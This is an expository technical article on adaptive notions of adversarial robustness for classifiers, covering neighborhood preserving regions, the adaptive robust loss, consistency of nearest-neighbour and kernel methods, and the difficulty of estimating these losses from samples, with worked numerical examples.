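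On the three intervals, the negative input closest to 0 is 1.2, and the point halfway between them is 0.6. Every point to the left of 0 is closer to 0 than to 1.2, so the region at 0 is everything below 0.6. For the input 6, the closest negative input is 2, so the region is everything above 4. The negative input 1.6 has positive data on both sides, and its region runs from 1.3, halfway to 1, up to 3.8, halfway to 6.

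*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) is an earlier method that also replaced the ball with a region that depends on the data. It lets the adversary move each training input anywhere in its Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to that input than to any other training input, so training no longer uses a radius. If the training inputs are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.2, the Voronoi cell of 0.5 runs from 0.25 to 0.75. The neighborhood preserving region of 0.5 is everything below 0.85, because it includes all points closer to 0.5 than to the negative input, 1.2.

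Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue against balls for data on thin surfaces, where most directions lead off the surface. Suppose two parallel sheets, one for each class, are a distance 2 apart, and each training input has a ball of radius 1 around it. A point between the sheets, 0.5 from its own, is inside a ball only if a training input from its class lies within 0.87 of it, measured along the sheet. The nearest-neighbour rule labels the point correctly if that distance is less than 1.41, so it needs less data. For sheets with $k$ dimensions, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that guarantees based on balls need more training inputs than the nearest-neighbour rule, by a factor that grows at least as fast as $2^{k/2}$.

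### The adaptive robust loss

Chowdhury and Urner keep the ball but let the ideal classifier set its size. For any classifier $h$, let $B^h(x)$ be its constant-label ball at $x$, the largest ball around $x$ on which $h$ outputs a single label. The adaptive robust loss is

$$\ell^{ar}(h, x, y) = 1 \text{ if } h(x) \ne y \text{ or } B^{h^B}(x) \not\subseteq B^h(x), \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

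A classifier therefore fails at an input if it mislabels the input or if its constant-label ball there is smaller than the ideal classifier's. On the three intervals, the input 0 is 1.1 away from the ideal boundary, so its ball runs from −1.1 to 1.1. The ball at 6 runs from 4 to 8. The required radius is only 0.1 at the input 1 but 3 at the input 7.

This loss distinguishes classifiers that a shared radius could not. In Chowdhury and Urner's four-point example, the ideal classifier tolerates a change of 0.55 at the point $(1, 0.9)$. The horizontal boundary passes only 0.1 from that point, so it fails there and has an adaptive robust loss of 1/4. Under Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's requirement, it also fails only at that point.

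Chowdhury and Urner point out that $\ell^{ar}$ is not a loss function in the usual sense, because its value depends on $h^B$ as well as on the classifier and the example. Computing it requires knowing the distribution, so they also propose a version that uses only a sample.

### How the two requirements differ

Neither 2021 paper compares its region with the other's, but comparing them on the three intervals requires only arithmetic. The last column of this table gives a smaller ball, with a radius of half the distance from the input to the opposite class.

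| Input | Neighborhood preserving region | Ideal constant-label ball | Half-distance ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.6 | −1.1 to 1.1 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| 1 | below 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 1.6 | 1.3 to 3.8 | 1.1 to 2.1 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| 6 | above 4 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| 7 | above 4.5 | 4 to 10 | 4.5 to 9.5 |

At the input 0, neither region contains the other. The neighborhood preserving region leaves out 0.8, a positive input, because 0.8 is closer to 1.2 than to 0. The point is still protected because it belongs to its own region and to those of other positive inputs nearby. The constant-label ball includes 0.8 but ends at −1.1 on the other side. There is no negative input there, and the ball ends only because it must extend equally far in every direction.

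The half-distance ball fits inside both regions for any distribution and any metric. Let $d$ be the distance from $x$ to the opposite class, and let $z$ be less than $d/2$ away from $x$. By the triangle inequality, every input of the opposite class is more than $d/2$ away from $z$. So $z$ is closer to $x$ than to the opposite class, which puts it in $V_x$, and the ideal classifier gives it the same label as $x$. This holds for every point in the half-distance ball, so the ideal constant-label ball is at least as large. A classifier that meets either requirement at an input therefore keeps the same label under any change smaller than half the distance to the opposite class.

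The same classifier can score very differently under the two requirements. Suppose a classifier turns negative at 1.05 instead of 1.1 but is otherwise ideal. It still makes no errors on the data. Under Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's requirement, it fails only at inputs between 0.9 and 1, which make up 3.6% of the data, because their regions extend beyond 1.05. Under the adaptive robust loss, it fails at every input in $[0, 1]$, or 36% of the data, because the constant-label ball around each one is now slightly too small. Even a far smaller shift in the same direction would give 36%.

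This makes the exact adaptive robust loss harsh on learned classifiers, whose boundaries are never in exactly the right place. For learning from samples, both papers use somewhat smaller regions.

### Why the ideal classifier loses no accuracy

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that the astuteness of the ideal classifier on the regions $V_x$ equals the accuracy of the Bayes classifier. Take a positive input $x$ and any point $z$ in $V_x$. The distance from $z$ to the positive class is at most its distance to $x$, so

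$$\rho(z, S^+) \le \rho(z, x) < \rho(z, S^-),$$

and the ideal classifier labels $z$ positive. The same argument works for negative inputs. The ideal classifier thus outputs the Bayes label of $x$ throughout $V_x$, and it fails only on examples whose actual label differs from the Bayes label. No classifier can do better, because astuteness never exceeds accuracy. The argument leaves out inputs on the border between two touching classes, where both distances are zero, but in ordinary cases these have probability zero.

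If someone flipped 20% of the labels on the three intervals at random, the Bayes classifier would be right 80% of the time, and the ideal classifier's astuteness would also be 80%. Without noise, both figures are 100%.

The corresponding result for the adaptive robust loss follows from the definition, because the ideal classifier never changes its label within its own constant-label ball. Its adaptive robust loss therefore equals its ordinary loss. But the same would be true if the reference were a Bayes classifier that switches labels at 1.01 and 5.9, which is a poor standard of robustness. So the case for $h^B$ needs an argument about robustness as well as accuracy.

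### Is the ideal classifier also the most robust?

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove a second theorem about classifiers that are as accurate as the Bayes classifier even when they must be correct throughout a region $U_x$ for each input $x$. For such a classifier, $U_x$ cannot strictly contain $V_x$ at every input. In the proof, a region that grows beyond $V_x$ must overlap the region of an input with the opposite label, and no classifier can give the overlap both labels.

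The theorem is false as worded, and the three intervals provide a counterexample. Let $U_x$ be the set of all inputs that the ideal classifier labels the same way as $x$. For a positive input, $U_x$ is everything up to 1.1 and everything from 4 upwards. $U_x$ strictly contains $V_x$ for every input $x$, yet the ideal classifier is correct throughout $U_x$. The proof fails because the region at 0 can grow from 0.6 to 1.1 without touching the region of any negative input.

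A closely related statement does hold. If a classifier's astuteness on the regions $V_x$ equals the Bayes accuracy, it must agree with the ideal classifier everywhere except at ties. To see why, take a point $z$ that is closer to the positive class than to the negative class. Some positive input is closer to $z$ than any negative input, so its region contains $z$. The regions of all inputs in a small ball around that positive input also contain $z$, and the ball has positive probability because its centre is in the support. The classifier must be robustly correct at almost all of these inputs, so it must label $z$ positive. Any other accurate classifier therefore changes its label within some region $V_x$, and cannot keep all of the ideal classifier's robustness while adding more elsewhere.

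A similar limit applies to constant-label balls if the two classes have a closest pair of inputs, as they do here with 1 and 1.2. The ideal boundary passes halfway between them. If another accurate classifier had larger constant-label balls at both inputs, the balls would overlap, and points in the overlap would need both labels. So no accurate classifier can have strictly larger balls at every input.

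Another accurate classifier can be more robust than the ideal classifier in some parts of the space, so Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe the ideal classifier as a local maximum. If the boundary moves from 1.1 to 1.15, the classifier still makes no errors. The input 1 now tolerates a change of 0.15 instead of 0.1, while the input 1.2 tolerates only 0.05. Someone who worries mainly about attacks on positive inputs might reasonably prefer this classifier, and that preference is consistent with the theory.

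If classifiers are compared only by the size of their constant-label balls, the ideal classifier can even be worse than another accurate classifier. Moving its boundary at 4 to 3 lets every input in $[6, 7]$ tolerate a change larger by 1. No negative input's ball shrinks, because the boundary at 1.1 already limits those balls and none of them extends beyond 2.9. The new classifier is therefore more robust at some inputs without being less robust at any, although Chowdhury and Urner's stated aim is a classifier that is "everywhere as robust as possible". Their loss is zero for both classifiers, so it does not reflect the improvement.

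Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's requirement counts the same move as a failure on all negative inputs, 29% of the data, because those inputs' regions extend to at least 3.6 on the right. Whether the move is a failure depends on what the adversary can do. If an adversary can shift inputs in either direction, only the nearest boundary matters, and moving the far boundary to 3 is an improvement. If an adversary can only increase an input's value, the move makes negative inputs easier to attack.

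### Inputs whose labels are a coin flip

Inputs with $\eta(x)$ exactly $\frac12$ have no likelier label. Chowdhury and Urner assume that such inputs have probability zero. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri allow them, and their classifier labels them positive, but they consider it arbitrary to demand robustness around an arbitrary label. The region of such an input is therefore just the input itself. In addition, every other input treats coin-flip inputs as if they had the opposite label. The full definition for an input with $\eta(x) > \frac12$ is

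$$V_x = \{z : \rho(x, z) < \rho(z, S^- \cup S^{1/2})\},$$

where $S^{1/2}$ is the set of coin-flip inputs.

If there were a fourth interval, $[4.5, 5]$, with coin-flip labels, the region at 6 would shrink from everything above 4 to everything above 5.5, even though the ideal classifier would output positive from 3.25 upwards. The accuracy result would still hold, because every classifier is right half the time on coin-flip inputs. The agreement result would be weaker. A point such as 5.2, whose closest input has a coin-flip label, would be in no region, so accurate classifiers could label it differently without penalty.

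The definition also doesn't account for how much more likely one label is than the other. If the probability of a positive label on the fourth interval were 50.1%, the region at 6 would again be everything above 4, but at 49.9% it would be everything above 5.5. A learner would need a very large sample to tell these two distributions apart.

### The metric is still a choice

The two definitions replace the shared radius with distances taken from the data, but someone still has to choose the metric that determines which class is closest. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's definitions work with any metric. When the data has two features, changing the units of one can change which class is closest. This can't happen with a single feature, because changing its units scales all distances equally.

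Suppose each input records a weight in kilograms and a length in centimetres. The only positive input is $(10, 10)$, the only negative input is $(12, 12)$, and the metric is straight-line distance. Adding 3 kg to the positive input's weight gives $(13, 10)$, which is 3 away from the positive input and 2.24 from the negative one. It is therefore outside the positive input's region, and a classifier may label it negative. If length is recorded in millimetres instead, the distances are 3 and about 20, so the changed input is inside the region and a classifier must ignore the change.

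A change in length has the opposite result. If the length of the positive input increases by 1.5 cm, the changed version is 1.5 away from the positive input and 2.06 from the negative one, so it is inside the region. With length in millimetres, the distances are 15 and 5.4, so it is outside. The choice of unit doesn't change the objects, their labels or the accuracy of the Bayes classifier.

Images avoid this problem because pixel values share a unit, but the choice of norm raises a similar one. It can even determine whether inputs need different radii. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) constructs a set of points that are all at $\ell_2$ distance 1 from a curved boundary but at various $\ell_\infty$ distances from it. The largest safe radius would be the same for all these points under $\ell_2$ but would vary from point to point under $\ell_\infty$.

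The choice of norm can also move the ideal boundary. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) take two concentric spheres, one for each class. Under $\ell_2$, the points equally far from both classes form a third sphere halfway between them. An $\ell_\infty$ ball is a cube, and in high dimensions a cube's corners are much farther from its centre than its faces are. A small cube can therefore touch the inner sphere with a face and the outer sphere with its corners. Its centre then lies on the $\ell_\infty$ boundary, very close to the inner sphere.

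If the spheres have radii 1 and 3, the $\ell_2$ boundary is at distance 1 from both in any number of dimensions. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, the smallest $\ell_2$ distance between the $\ell_\infty$ boundary and the inner sphere is 0.26 in 100 dimensions and 0.05 in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. A classifier that is ideal under $\ell_\infty$ can therefore change its label after an $\ell_2$ change one-twentieth as large as an $\ell_2$-ideal classifier would withstand. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that in general no single boundary is optimally robust in all norms, and they expect the boundaries to differ whenever the class regions are curved.

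Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this result to reinterpret tests that Schott and colleagues published in 2018. A network trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes was only 35% accurate under $\ell_2$ attacks, and one of Schott and colleagues' own models was 80% accurate under $\ell_2$ attacks but 8% accurate under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Schott and colleagues described the first network as overfitted to the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that it did exactly what it was trained to do. The figures are consistent with their theorem but cannot confirm that the theorem explains them, because a trained network's boundary may be far from ideal under both norms.

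## Which learning methods reach the ideal classifier as data grow?

Anyone who knows the distribution can write down the nearest-support Bayes classifier, but a learning method sees only a sample. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a method neighborhood consistent if its classifiers approach the ideal one in both accuracy and robustness as the sample grows. They test a learned classifier on slightly smaller regions than $V_x$. The shrinking factor $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1, and the region of a positive input $x$ becomes

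$$V_x^\kappa = \{z : \rho(x, z) < \kappa\, \rho(z, S^- \cup S^{1/2})\}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, a point belongs to the region only if it is more than twice as far from the opposite class as from $x$. On the three intervals, the full region of the input 0 is everything below 0.6. It shrinks to the interval from −10.8 to 0.57 at $\kappa = 0.9$, and from −1.2 to 0.4 at $\kappa = 0.5$.

Write $A(g, \mathcal{D})$ for the accuracy of the Bayes classifier and, as before, $h_n$ for the learned classifier. The method is neighborhood consistent if, for every distribution, every $\kappa < 1$ and all positive $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, once $n$ is large enough,

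$$\Pr\left( A_{V^\kappa}(h_n, \mathcal{D}) \ge A(g, \mathcal{D}) - \epsilon \right) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

The factor $\kappa$ matters because the full regions can stretch to infinity. Suppose the plane contains one positive and one negative input, 1 unit apart. The ideal boundary is the line halfway between them, and each full region is the whole half-plane on one side. A learned boundary tilted about the midpoint by just a hundredth of a degree cuts into both half-planes far from the data, so its astuteness is zero. At $\kappa = 0.9$ each region is a disc of radius 4.7, and a boundary tilted by less than 6 degrees cuts into neither disc.

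Neighborhood consistency is still much harder to achieve than ordinary consistency. A classifier can be accurate despite being wrong at a few scattered points, because those points carry little probability. For neighborhood consistency, a single wrong point counts as an error for every input whose region contains it. The regions also include points where no data fall, so the method must label those points correctly using examples some distance away.

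### Nearest neighbours need more neighbours

The $k$-nearest-neighbour method gives a point the majority label among the $k$ closest training examples. For ordinary consistency, $k$ must grow without limit as $n$ grows, so that label noise averages out, and $k/n$ must shrink to zero, so that the neighbours are close. Neighborhood consistency also needs $k$ to grow faster than $\log n$. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that this is enough in any dimension, and that slower growth fails on a very simple distribution.

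In their counterexample, inputs are uniform on $[0, 1]$ and the probability of a positive label at $x$ is $x$. The Bayes classifier switches from negative to positive at 0.5. With a million examples, about 50,000 fall between 0.3 and 0.35, and for $k = 21$ they form 2,380 separate groups of 21 neighbours. Each label is positive with probability at least 0.3, so a group has a positive majority with probability at least 2.6%. We therefore expect at least 60 such groups, and the nearest-neighbour classifier wrongly outputs positive near the middle of each.

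The wrong stretches are short, so they barely reduce ordinary accuracy. But at $\kappa = 0.5$, every input between 0.275 and 0.4 has a region that contains the whole stretch from 0.3 to 0.35, so one bad group alone makes the classifier fail on 12.5% of the data. With $k = 201$ there are only 248 groups, and each has a positive majority with probability below 1 in 100,000, so probably none is bad.

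The general argument compares the same two quantities. For inputs at a distance $\Delta$ below 0.5, the probability that a group has the wrong majority is roughly

$$e^{-kD}, \qquad D = \tfrac12 \ln \frac{1}{1 - 4\Delta^2}.$$

If $k = C \log n$, the probability of a bad group equals $n^{-CD}$, while the number of separate groups grows almost as fast as $n$. $D$ is nearly zero where the label probability is close to 0.5, so for any $C$ there is a fixed region where $CD$ is below 1. The expected number of bad groups in that region grows without limit. If $k$ grows faster than $\log n$, the probability of a bad group falls faster than any power of $n$, so the expected number of bad groups goes to zero.

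Label noise causes all of these problems. When the input determines the label and the classes are well separated, even $k = 1$ can be enough. Chowdhury and Urner's theorem on nearest neighbours also assumes deterministic labels.

### A theorem for weighted votes

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri derive the positive result from a theorem about weight functions, a family of methods that label a point by a weighted vote of the training examples. The weights may depend on where the examples lie but not on their labels. In the nearest-neighbour method, for example, the $k$ closest examples each have weight $1/k$ and the rest have weight zero.

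The theorem has four conditions, of which the first is ordinary consistency and the second is locality. For a share $p$, the probability radius at a point is the radius of the smallest ball around it that holds at least a share $p$ of the data. For every $p > 0$, the total weight on examples outside this ball must vanish as $n$ grows, even at the point where that weight is largest. Stone's theorem, the classical 1977 consistency result, requires something similar, but only at a random input and with a fixed distance instead of the probability radius.

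The probability radius adjusts to the local scale. On the three intervals, a ball around 6.5 needs a radius of 0.07 to hold 5% of the data. A ball around 3, in the empty gap, needs a radius of 1.14, and all the data in it are negative, which matches the ideal label there.

The other two conditions ensure that enough labels enter every vote, and they use the splitting number $T$. Each choice of a point, a distance and a minimum weight picks out the training examples that are within that distance of the point and have at least that weight in its vote. $T$ is the number of different sets of examples that can arise in this way. Only $T$ sets need to be checked, even though the classifier must be right at infinitely many points. The theorem requires a threshold $t_n$ such that both $\log T / t_n$ and $t_n$ times the largest single weight go to zero.

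The proof starts from inputs that are safely inside their class. For such an input, every point of the shrunken region has a surrounding ball in which all data have the region's Bayes label with probability above $\frac12 + \Delta$. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that suitable choices of $p$ and $\Delta$ cover all but an arbitrarily small share of inputs, assuming that $\eta$ is continuous. A standard bound then limits the probability that any set of more than $t_n$ such examples has a misleading balance of labels to at most

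$$T\, e^{-t_n \Delta^2 / 2}.$$

For $k$-nearest neighbours in $d$ dimensions, $T$ is at most of order $n^{d+3}$, because balls can pick out only a limited number of subsets of a sample. With $t_n = \sqrt{d\, k \log n}$, both required quantities are of order $\sqrt{d \log n / k}$, which tends to zero exactly when $k$ grows faster than $\log n$.

The guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data, and in high dimensions the bound above needs a very large training set to be useful. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. With the usual count of subsets, the bound falls below 1 only for sets of more than 90,000 images, even if the labels are almost free of noise. This is a weakness of the proof, and nearest neighbours might do better than it implies, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a dataset of this kind.

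### Kernel classifiers and their tails

In a kernel classifier every example votes, with a weight proportional to $K(\rho(x, x_i)/h_n)$. The kernel $K$ is a decreasing function of distance, and the bandwidth $h_n$ sets the scale on which weights fall. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove neighborhood consistency under two familiar conditions and two additional ones. The familiar ones are that $K$ has a finite integral over the input space, and that $h_n$ goes to zero slowly enough for $n h_n^d$ to grow without limit. The additional ones are

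$$\frac{K(cx)}{K(x)} \to 0 \text{ as } x \to \infty, \text{ for every } c > 1, \qquad \frac{n}{\log n}\, K\!\left(\frac{x}{h_n}\right) \to \infty \text{ as } n \to \infty, \text{ for every } x \ge 0.$$

The condition on the tail of $K$ ensures that nearby examples determine the prediction at points where there are no data. Suppose 75% of the data sit at the input 0 and are negative, and 25% sit at the input 1 and are positive. The ideal boundary is at 0.5. With the polynomial kernel $K(x) = 1/(1 + x^2)$, each weight becomes proportional to the inverse square of the distance as the bandwidth shrinks, so the ratio between two weights approaches a constant. The larger class therefore outweighs the smaller one past the midpoint, and the boundary ends up at 0.63 however much data there is.

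For the Gaussian kernel $K(x) = e^{-x^2}$, the ratio $K(cx)/K(x)$ is $e^{-(c^2 - 1)x^2}$, which tends to 0 as $x$ grows for any $c > 1$, so a small difference in distance eventually outweighs any difference in the number of points. The boundary in the example is at about $0.5 + 0.55 h_n^2$, which tends to 0.5. The ratio also tends to 0 for the exponential kernel $e^{-x}$.

The bandwidth condition ensures that enough examples influence the classifier at every point, much as the requirement that $k$ grow faster than $\log n$ does. The condition is demanding when the kernel decays rapidly. For a Gaussian kernel, $h_n$ must shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, whereas ordinary consistency allows it to shrink like a negative power of $n$.

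### Histograms and empty cells

A histogram classifier divides the input space into cells, splits any cell that holds more than a set number of examples, and labels each remaining cell by majority vote. An empty cell gets a default label, say negative. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, illustrate the effect with positive inputs spread over $[0, 0.25)$ and negative inputs over $(0.5, 1]$. With enough data, the cell $[0.25, 0.5)$ appears. No example ever falls in it, so it is never split and always keeps the negative label.

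The classifier becomes perfectly accurate, but a tiny change to a positive input just below 0.25 can still flip its prediction. At a fixed radius of 0.1, it fails on every positive input above 0.15, which is 20% of the data if the classes are equally common. On the shrunken regions, it fails on every positive input above $0.25 - 0.25\kappa$. These inputs make up a share $\kappa$ of the positive class, or half of it at $\kappa = 0.5$. Defaulting to positive instead would only move the failures to negative inputs just above 0.5.

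Larger votes don't help, because these cells have no votes. A nearest-neighbour method doesn't have this problem, because every point has nearest examples, however far away.

### The experiment with two circles

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two kernel classifiers on an artificial distribution in the plane. Positive inputs make up 70% of the data and lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Negative inputs lie on a circle of radius 0.2 around $(0.5, 0)$. Because the smaller circle is off centre inside the larger one, the distance from a positive input to the negative class ranges from 0.3 to 1.3, so different inputs need regions of different sizes. Each label is flipped with probability 0.2, so the best possible astuteness is 0.8.

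One classifier used the exponential kernel with bandwidth $1/(10\sqrt{\log n})$, which meets the theorem's conditions. The other used the polynomial kernel $1/(1+x^2)$ with bandwidth $1/(10 n^{1/3})$, chosen to violate the tail condition. The results for each sample size are averages over three trials of 20 test points, and each test point's region was searched on a grid with a spacing of 0.01. The experiment covered $\kappa = 0.1$, 0.3 and 0.5.

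With the exponential kernel, astuteness approached 0.8 at all three values of $\kappa$, but more slowly for the larger regions. With the polynomial kernel, accuracy seemed to converge but astuteness did not, and the results were worse for larger $\kappa$.

The test supports the basic point that a classifier can be accurate without being robust on these regions. It can't measure a rate of convergence, because an average near 0.8 over 60 test points has a standard error of about 0.05. The test also uses regions well short of the full ones. At $\kappa = 0.5$, a region reaches a third of the way to the nearest opposite input, while the ideal boundary is halfway.

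It is also doubtful that the polynomial kernel's tail caused the failure. For inverse-square weights, the average vote of a whole circle has a simple formula, so we can calculate the classifier that this kernel approaches with unlimited data. It outputs negative inside a circle of radius 0.52 around $(0.35, 0)$. That boundary is in the wrong place, but it enters the shrunken regions only when $\kappa$ is above about 0.58, so the kernel should pass at all three tested values with enough data. A more likely cause is the kernel's narrow bandwidth, which is 0.01 at $n = 1{,}000$, compared with 0.038 for the exponential kernel. A narrow bandwidth averages fewer labels, and because 20% of the labels are wrong, small misclassified pockets appear near the data.

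The exponential kernel's success doesn't confirm the theorem either. The bandwidth condition requires a certain quantity to grow without limit, but at a distance of 1, that quantity doesn't exceed 1 until $n$ is about $10^{47}$. The classifier worked at sample sizes where the condition guarantees nothing, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary.

### What changes when the radius is fixed

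The earlier theory had a different ideal, the $r$-optimal classifier. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the classifier with the highest astuteness at a shared radius $r$. One can construct it by choosing one set of inputs for each label so that the sets are at least $2r$ apart and together contain as much correctly labelled probability as possible. Every input within $r$ of a set gets that set's label.

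Their training method, adversarial pruning, imitates this on a sample. It deletes as few examples as possible to leave those with different labels at least $2r$ apart, then trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. A standard matching algorithm efficiently finds the smallest set to delete when there are two labels. The problem is NP-hard with three or more, but approximations still guarantee the separation.

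On the three intervals with $r = 0.6$, pruning deletes every negative example, because keeping any of them would require deleting more examples in total. The classifier then labels the whole line positive, which is optimal at that radius but inaccurate. A neighborhood consistent method keeps all the examples, needs no radius and approaches the ideal boundaries.

Yang and colleagues tested pruning on nine two-class datasets, at $r = 0.3$ in $\ell_\infty$ distance with features scaled between 0 and 1. They measured how far an attack had to move correctly classified inputs to change their labels. For the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, pruning increased the average distance by a factor of 1.19 to 4.69, while adversarial training reduced it on eight of the nine datasets. Pruning also helped decision trees and random forests on every dataset.

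Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved the guarantee for this approach in a 2020 paper. They call a method $r$-consistent if its astuteness at any radius slightly below $r$ approaches the best possible astuteness at $r$. This slack in the radius plays the same role as $\kappa$. If the classes are more than $2r$ apart, nearest neighbours are $r$-consistent whenever $k/n$ goes to zero, even with $k = 1$, and so are kernel classifiers whose kernels have rapidly decaying tails. For other distributions, both methods are $r$-consistent after pruning, which removes close pairs with conflicting labels. Because of this pruning, nearest neighbours don't need the extra averaging that neighborhood consistency requires.

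They compared 1-nearest neighbour with histograms on two interlocking half-moons. Without noise, as the training data grew, the astuteness of nearest neighbours at radius 0.1 approached 1, while histograms fell to about 0.5. They suggest that the histogram cells shrink with more data, which brings empty cells closer to the inputs. With noise and pruning, nearest neighbours levelled off at about 0.8 and histograms at about 0.7.

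### Rates, finite samples and neural networks

Precise rates now exist for a fixed radius. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study how far the robust loss must exceed the Bayes error in the worst case over a class of distributions. For a class that includes the uniform example with label probability $x$, the excess is of order

$$n^{-2/3} + r .$$

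The first term vanishes as data accumulate, but the second remains even if the distribution is known, because some of the data always lie within $r$ of the boundary. Regions that stop at the boundary avoid the second term by definition, but they still need a counterpart of the first, which these results don't provide. Zhang and colleagues also assume that data occur throughout the input space, so they never have to label points off the support.

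They compared methods on 569 breast-cancer cases described by three features, averaging the error over 17 radii from 0 to 0.08. Their method, which fits local polynomials, had an error of 6.4%. Two adversarially trained neural networks had 6.8% and 7.0%, and nearest neighbours with pruning had 8.9%. Pruned nearest neighbours does well in theory as data grow, but it is evidently not the best choice at this sample size.

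*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) also uses the condition that $k$ grow faster than $\log n$, but applies it to distribution shift, where training and test data come from different distributions. The goal is to classify test inputs outside the support of the training data. The method requires a representation in which every test input lies closer to the training support than half the gap between classes, so the input can safely take the label of the closest class. These guarantees also hold only for large samples.

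*No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) develops a theory of consistency for neural network classifiers trained with a loss designed to withstand noisy labels and adversarial changes. The theory allows for many parameter settings to be equally good, but its notion of consistency does not involve neighborhood preserving regions. As of December 2026, there appear to be no published convergence rates, finite-sample bounds or neural-network results for neighborhood consistency.

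## Can adaptive robustness be measured from a sample?

Neighborhood consistency describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. Someone who has trained a classifier on a particular dataset also wants to know how robust that classifier is. At a fixed radius, the robust loss on an example depends only on the classifier and that example, so an evaluator can check each test example separately and average the results. With 500 test examples, the standard error of this average is at most 2.2 percentage points.

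The adaptive robust loss does not allow this, because it also depends on the unknown nearest-support Bayes classifier. Chowdhury and Urner acknowledge that one cannot straightforwardly estimate the loss from a sample. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe their regions as "not computable in practice", and they could test their two kernel classifiers only because they had designed the distribution themselves. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) write that the drawback of both notions is that the learner doesn't have the correct perturbation type, so it cannot readily evaluate a classifier against it.

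### One rare example can decide the score

A small change to the three intervals shows how severe the problem is. The positive intervals are still $[0, 1]$ and $[6, 7]$, and the negative interval is still $[1.2, 2]$, but one input in a thousand is now the point 5.9, with a negative label. This moves the ideal boundary between 2 and 6 from 4 to 5.95, halfway between 5.9 and 6.

With the rare point, a classifier that changes its label at 1.1 and 5.95 is ideal, and its adaptive robust loss is 0. Without the point, its label at an input such as 6 should stay the same under a change of 2, but it does so only up to a change of 0.05. The classifier fails at every input in $[6, 7]$, so its loss is $1/2.8$, or about 0.36. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's requirement gives the same two losses, even on regions shrunk to $\kappa = 0.5$. By contrast, the robust loss at a fixed radius of 0.1 is 1.8% without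 the point and 1.9% with it.

A sample of 500 examples misses the rare point with probability $0.999^{500}$, or about 0.61. A sample without the point looks exactly like one from the original distribution, so no test can distinguish them. Suppose a method for estimating the loss reports less than 0.18 with probability $a$ on the original distribution, where the true value is 0.36. On the distribution with the rare point, where the true value is 0, it must then report 0.18 or more with probability at least $0.61(1 - a)$. Whatever $a$ is, one of these probabilities is at least 0.37, so every method has an error of about 0.18 or more at least 37% of the time on one of the two distributions.

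More data helps with this point, since a sample of 10,000 examples has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing it. But for any sample size, some distribution has a point rare enough to cause the same problem, such as one with probability 0.00005 when there are 10,000 examples.

A learner who never sees the rare point can still find a good classifier. One with its second boundary at 4 has an adaptive robust loss of 0 without the rare point and only 0.001 with it, because it mislabels only 5.9 and its boundary is farther from the inputs in $[6, 7]$ than it needs to be. The difficulty is in judging a given classifier, because the learner can't tell whether one with its second boundary at 5.95 is ideal or fails on more than a third of the data.

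### Taking the radius from the data

Chowdhury and Urner propose a substitute that anyone can compute. For an example $(x_i, y_i)$ in a sample $S$, let $\rho_S(x_i, y_i)$ be the distance from $x_i$ to the closest example in $S$ with a different label. Choose a constant $c$ and give the example a ball of radius $c\,\rho_S(x_i, y_i)$. The empirical adaptive robust loss is the share of examples whose ball the classifier does not label correctly throughout:

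$$L_S^{c}(h) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\left[\, h(z) \ne y_i \text{ for some } z \in B_{c\,\rho_S(x_i, y_i)}(x_i) \,\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

If $c$ is at most 1/2, these demands never contradict each other. Two examples with different labels at distance $D$ have radii of at most $D/2$ each, so their open balls cannot overlap. Any larger $c$ makes some balls overlap in every sample with two labels, because the closest two examples with different labels, at distance $D$, both have radius $cD$. Chowdhury and Urner suggest that larger values may also be safe for some data, depending on how the boundary curves, but this does not hold for full balls. At $c = 2/3$, which they use for training in their experiments, about 7% of each ball around the closest pair in the plane lies beyond the line halfway between the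 two examples.

When the input determines the label, the estimated radius is never too small. The sample contains only part of the opposite class, so the closest sampled member is at least as far away as the closest member of the class. With 1,000 examples from the original three intervals, the largest negative example is typically about 0.003 below 2, so the estimated radius at the input 6 with $c = 1/2$ is about 2.0014 instead of 2. If the distribution includes the rare point and the sample misses it, the estimated radius is still about 2, although half the true distance to the negative class is 0.05.

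Even on a very large sample, the substitute is more lenient than the adaptive robust loss. At $c = 1/2$ it tests half-distance balls, which are often smaller than the ideal classifier's constant-label balls. For the classifier that turns negative at 1.05 instead of 1.1, the adaptive robust loss is 36%, but the empirical loss tends to 3.6%. This leniency is probably an advantage in practice, because a tiny misplacement of the boundary adds little to the loss.

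At $c = 1/2$, the ideal classifier fails at a few sampled inputs. The balls around the two sampled inputs on either side of the gap between 1 and 1.2 meet at the midpoint between those inputs, which is almost never exactly 1.1, the ideal classifier's boundary. In 1,000 examples, we should expect about three such failures across both gaps. With $c = 0.45$, they practically disappear.

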